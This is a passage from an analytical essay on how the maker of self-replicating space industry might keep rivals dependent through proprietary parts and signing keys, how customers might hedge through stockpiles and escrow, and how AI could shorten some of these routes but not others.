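Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power". This would be true if both sides kept growing at the same exponential rate, because their relative sizes would stay the same, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains. If growth instead gets faster as an economy gets bigger, the leader pulls further ahead.

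The rival's first machines might also replicate more slowly. If they took two years to double instead of one, a 16-fold lead would grow to 512-fold in ten years. If the rival switched to a one-year design after four years, the lead would stop growing at 64-fold.

But the maker couldn't keep doubling forever. It might slow down because it ran out of good sites or wanted goods more than factories. If it stopped growing when it had a 16-fold lead, a rival doubling every year would catch up in four years. In the last row of the table, where the maker slows down after two years, the rival would catch up about two years after its first independent copy.

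A temporary lead could have permanent effects if the maker used it to take resources that the rival couldn't replace. Metzger and colleagues point out that the ice at the Moon's poles is limited. Forethought considers the much larger resources of space, where all but a billionth of the Sun's energy goes without reaching Earth, but is uncertain whether the largest economy could seize nearly all of them. If the two sides shared them in proportion to their industries, a maker whose industry was 16 times as large would get 94 percent. The rival's late start might hardly matter if there was plenty for both.

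The military value of a lead is even less certain. The notes to Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that an economy twice as large as its rival's could have a 30-year advantage in technology, enough for military dominance. But the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States in the 1970s, even though its economy was much smaller by most estimates.

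### What the maker can do about it

The maker could change the vitamin in every generation of machines. A rival that had stockpiled old chips couldn't use them in new units, and software written for one model might not run the next. But a rival that had freed an old unit from its dependency could keep copying the old design, so changing the vitamin helps only if the new machines are so much better that an industry based on the old ones can't compete. It also forces honest customers to keep several kinds of spare parts.

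Another way to hinder substitutes is to use a controller that can't adjust to them. Ellery and Eiben want to fix the settings of their replicator's control circuits so that the machine can't learn. Such a controller might not adapt to a rival's slightly different motor. But the two researchers recognize that each new machine also differs slightly from its parent and needs some adjustment.

Cheap vitamins would give customers less reason to look for a replacement. Suppose a replacement project costs $2 billion. If the maker charges $1 million more for each copy's vitamins than they would cost the customer to make, the project pays for itself after 2,000 copies. A customer that starts with one unit and doubles every year reaches that number in 11 years. If the maker cuts the extra charge to $10,000, the project pays for itself after 200,000 copies, which takes 18 years. Because the number of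 copies grows exponentially, a hundredfold cut in the extra charge delays the payoff by only seven years. A state that fears losing its supply may start the project whatever the vitamins cost.

The safest choice for the maker is to sell products instead of replicators. Customers could buy metal, fuel or electricity from space without having a machine that copies itself. In the hypothetical, the rival would then have to build its own replicator in six years, and the maker would keep its 64-fold lead. But the maker would have to make everything itself, and a customer might feel even more dependent than it would with its own factory.

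Dercuano's *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, an online note, suggests an arrangement between these two, in which two types of robot build each other but neither builds its own kind. A customer with ten of the first type can make any number of the second, but growth is linear. If each robot makes ten a year, the customer gets 100 new machines every year. To grow exponentially, the customer would need the construction programs and materials for both types. A maker could withhold the program for building the first type, but programs can be copied, so one leak would be enough to supply every customer.

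### What the holder can do about it

A customer can prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling vitamins, but a growing industry uses up a stockpile very quickly. If the customer has s spare sets for each unit it owns, the stockpile allows

log₂(1 + s)

further doublings. One spare set per unit is enough for one doubling. To keep doubling every year through a four-year replacement project, a customer with 64 units would need 15 spare sets for each, or 960 in all. The maker would probably notice such a large order. A smaller stockpile is more useful for repairs while the customer's engineers work on a substitute.

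Escrow with a neutral party works well for renewal codes, which the customer can use the same day. Chip plans would be much less useful to a customer without a chip plant. To protect against losing the supply of chips, the neutral party would have to hold a stock of them or own a working plant.

The customer may refuse to buy a dependent machine. Ellery doubts that people will forgo self-replicating machines, because the machines are so useful. Forethought's interview on growth similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable. A country that refuses alone could fall far behind neighbours that accept, but a group of large buyers could bargain for better terms, as the opponents of sterile seed in effect did.

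Buying a dependent machine while developing an independent one might be better than refusing. A customer that bought one unit and doubled its stock every year would have 64 after six years, when a country that had refused would be finishing its first. If the maker then blocked only further copying, the customer would still have 64 working factories to help it build substitutes. If the maker could also shut down production, the customer might have nothing. A guarantee that existing factories would keep running could therefore be worth more to this customer than cheap vitamins.

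### How AI changes both sides

AI is likely to shorten some routes much more than others. In the earlier example, a rival needed 1,840 engineer-months to program a new controller, mostly for 300 production processes that took six months each. Suppose four of those months go to analysing the old machine and writing code, and two to testing on the factory. If AI makes the analysis and coding ten times as fast, each process takes 2.4 months. The team of fifty then finishes in about 15 months instead of three years.

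If the 12 years needed for a chip plant consist of two years of design and software and ten years of building, adjusting and testing, the same tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 10.2 years.

The main reason is that physical experiments take time. A silicon wafer can take two or three months to pass through an advanced chip plant. If each round of changes takes three months and depends on the results of the last, 40 rounds take ten years, however fast the engineers think. AI might reduce the number of rounds by choosing better changes, and a plant for simpler chips would finish each round sooner, so the time saved is hard to predict.

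Limited evidence from 2026 fits this difference. Language-model systems can attack and revise logic locks without building anything. The engineers on China's extreme-ultraviolet lithography project presumably had good AI tools too, but their known problems were with mirrors and light sources. Neither example shows how much time AI saved.

If AI could direct robots in the workshop, the physical work might go faster too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats the time lags in improving AI separately for each kind of progress, because new software can come into use much sooner than new chip factories. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. But an economy can produce ten times as much by running ten times as many factories, which doesn't make any one series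 of experiments ten times as fast.

AI could also help a rival that had never captured anything. In 2020 Borgue and Hein rejected larger, more complete replicators partly because the AI systems to run them didn't exist yet. If AI shortened independent development from six years to three, a rival could build its own replicators before it could overcome a dependency that held for four years.

The maker could also use AI to look for weaknesses in its own locks before it sold anything, and to redesign its machines more often. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a company staffed by AI systems would have far fewer leaks, because no human employees would know the secrets. If so, a rival could no longer hire the maker's former engineers, as China hired ASML's. But the secrets would then be in computer systems, and someone might copy them all at once.

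AI would also make the maker's industry grow faster if it automated the factories. In the growth formula, the maker's lead depends only on the ratio of replacement time to doubling time. If AI cut the replacement time from four years to two and the doubling time from one year to six months, the maker would still have a 16-fold lead. The lead would shrink if AI sped up copying the maker's machines more than building them, which is likely at first if software improves before robots do.

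### One key for everyone's industry

A dependency that works against a rival also works against everyone else who uses the machines. If every replicator needs permissions signed with one key, whoever controls that key can stop all of them from growing, and perhaps from producing. The maker's government could seize the key, or a new owner could buy the company and change the terms.

A thief who copied the key could sign permissions for any rival. Someone who destroyed it could do more harm, because the maker could no longer renew licences. If every factory had a one-year licence and the expiry dates were spread evenly over the year, half the factories would stop within six months and all of them within a year, unless the maker could replace the key in machines designed to accept only the old one.

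The potential damage would grow with the industry. Metzger and colleagues calculate that a lunar industry whose energy use tripled every year could overtake the United States in about 11 years. They also hope it would build satellites to beam solar power to Earth, in which case a lost key could cause power cuts on Earth.

Freitas and Merkle treat the number of sources that control a replicator as a separate design choice from their location. A maker could therefore split control among several parties, for example by dividing the signing key into five shares and requiring any three to sign a permission. A thief would then have to steal three shares, and a saboteur would have to destroy three. If any k of n shares are enough, theft takes k and sabotage takes n − k + 1, so lowering k makes sabotage harder but theft easier. No choice of k and n protects a customer if enough of the holders agree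 to cut that customer off.

Splitting the supply of a physical part is harder. Ellery and Eiben warn that their central supply depots would become traffic bottlenecks as replicators multiplied, so a large industry would need several depots. Extra depots and chip plants would also keep customers supplied if an accident or attack closed one. But each would be another place where a rival might buy or steal the part, and a second plant under separate ownership would end the maker's monopoly.
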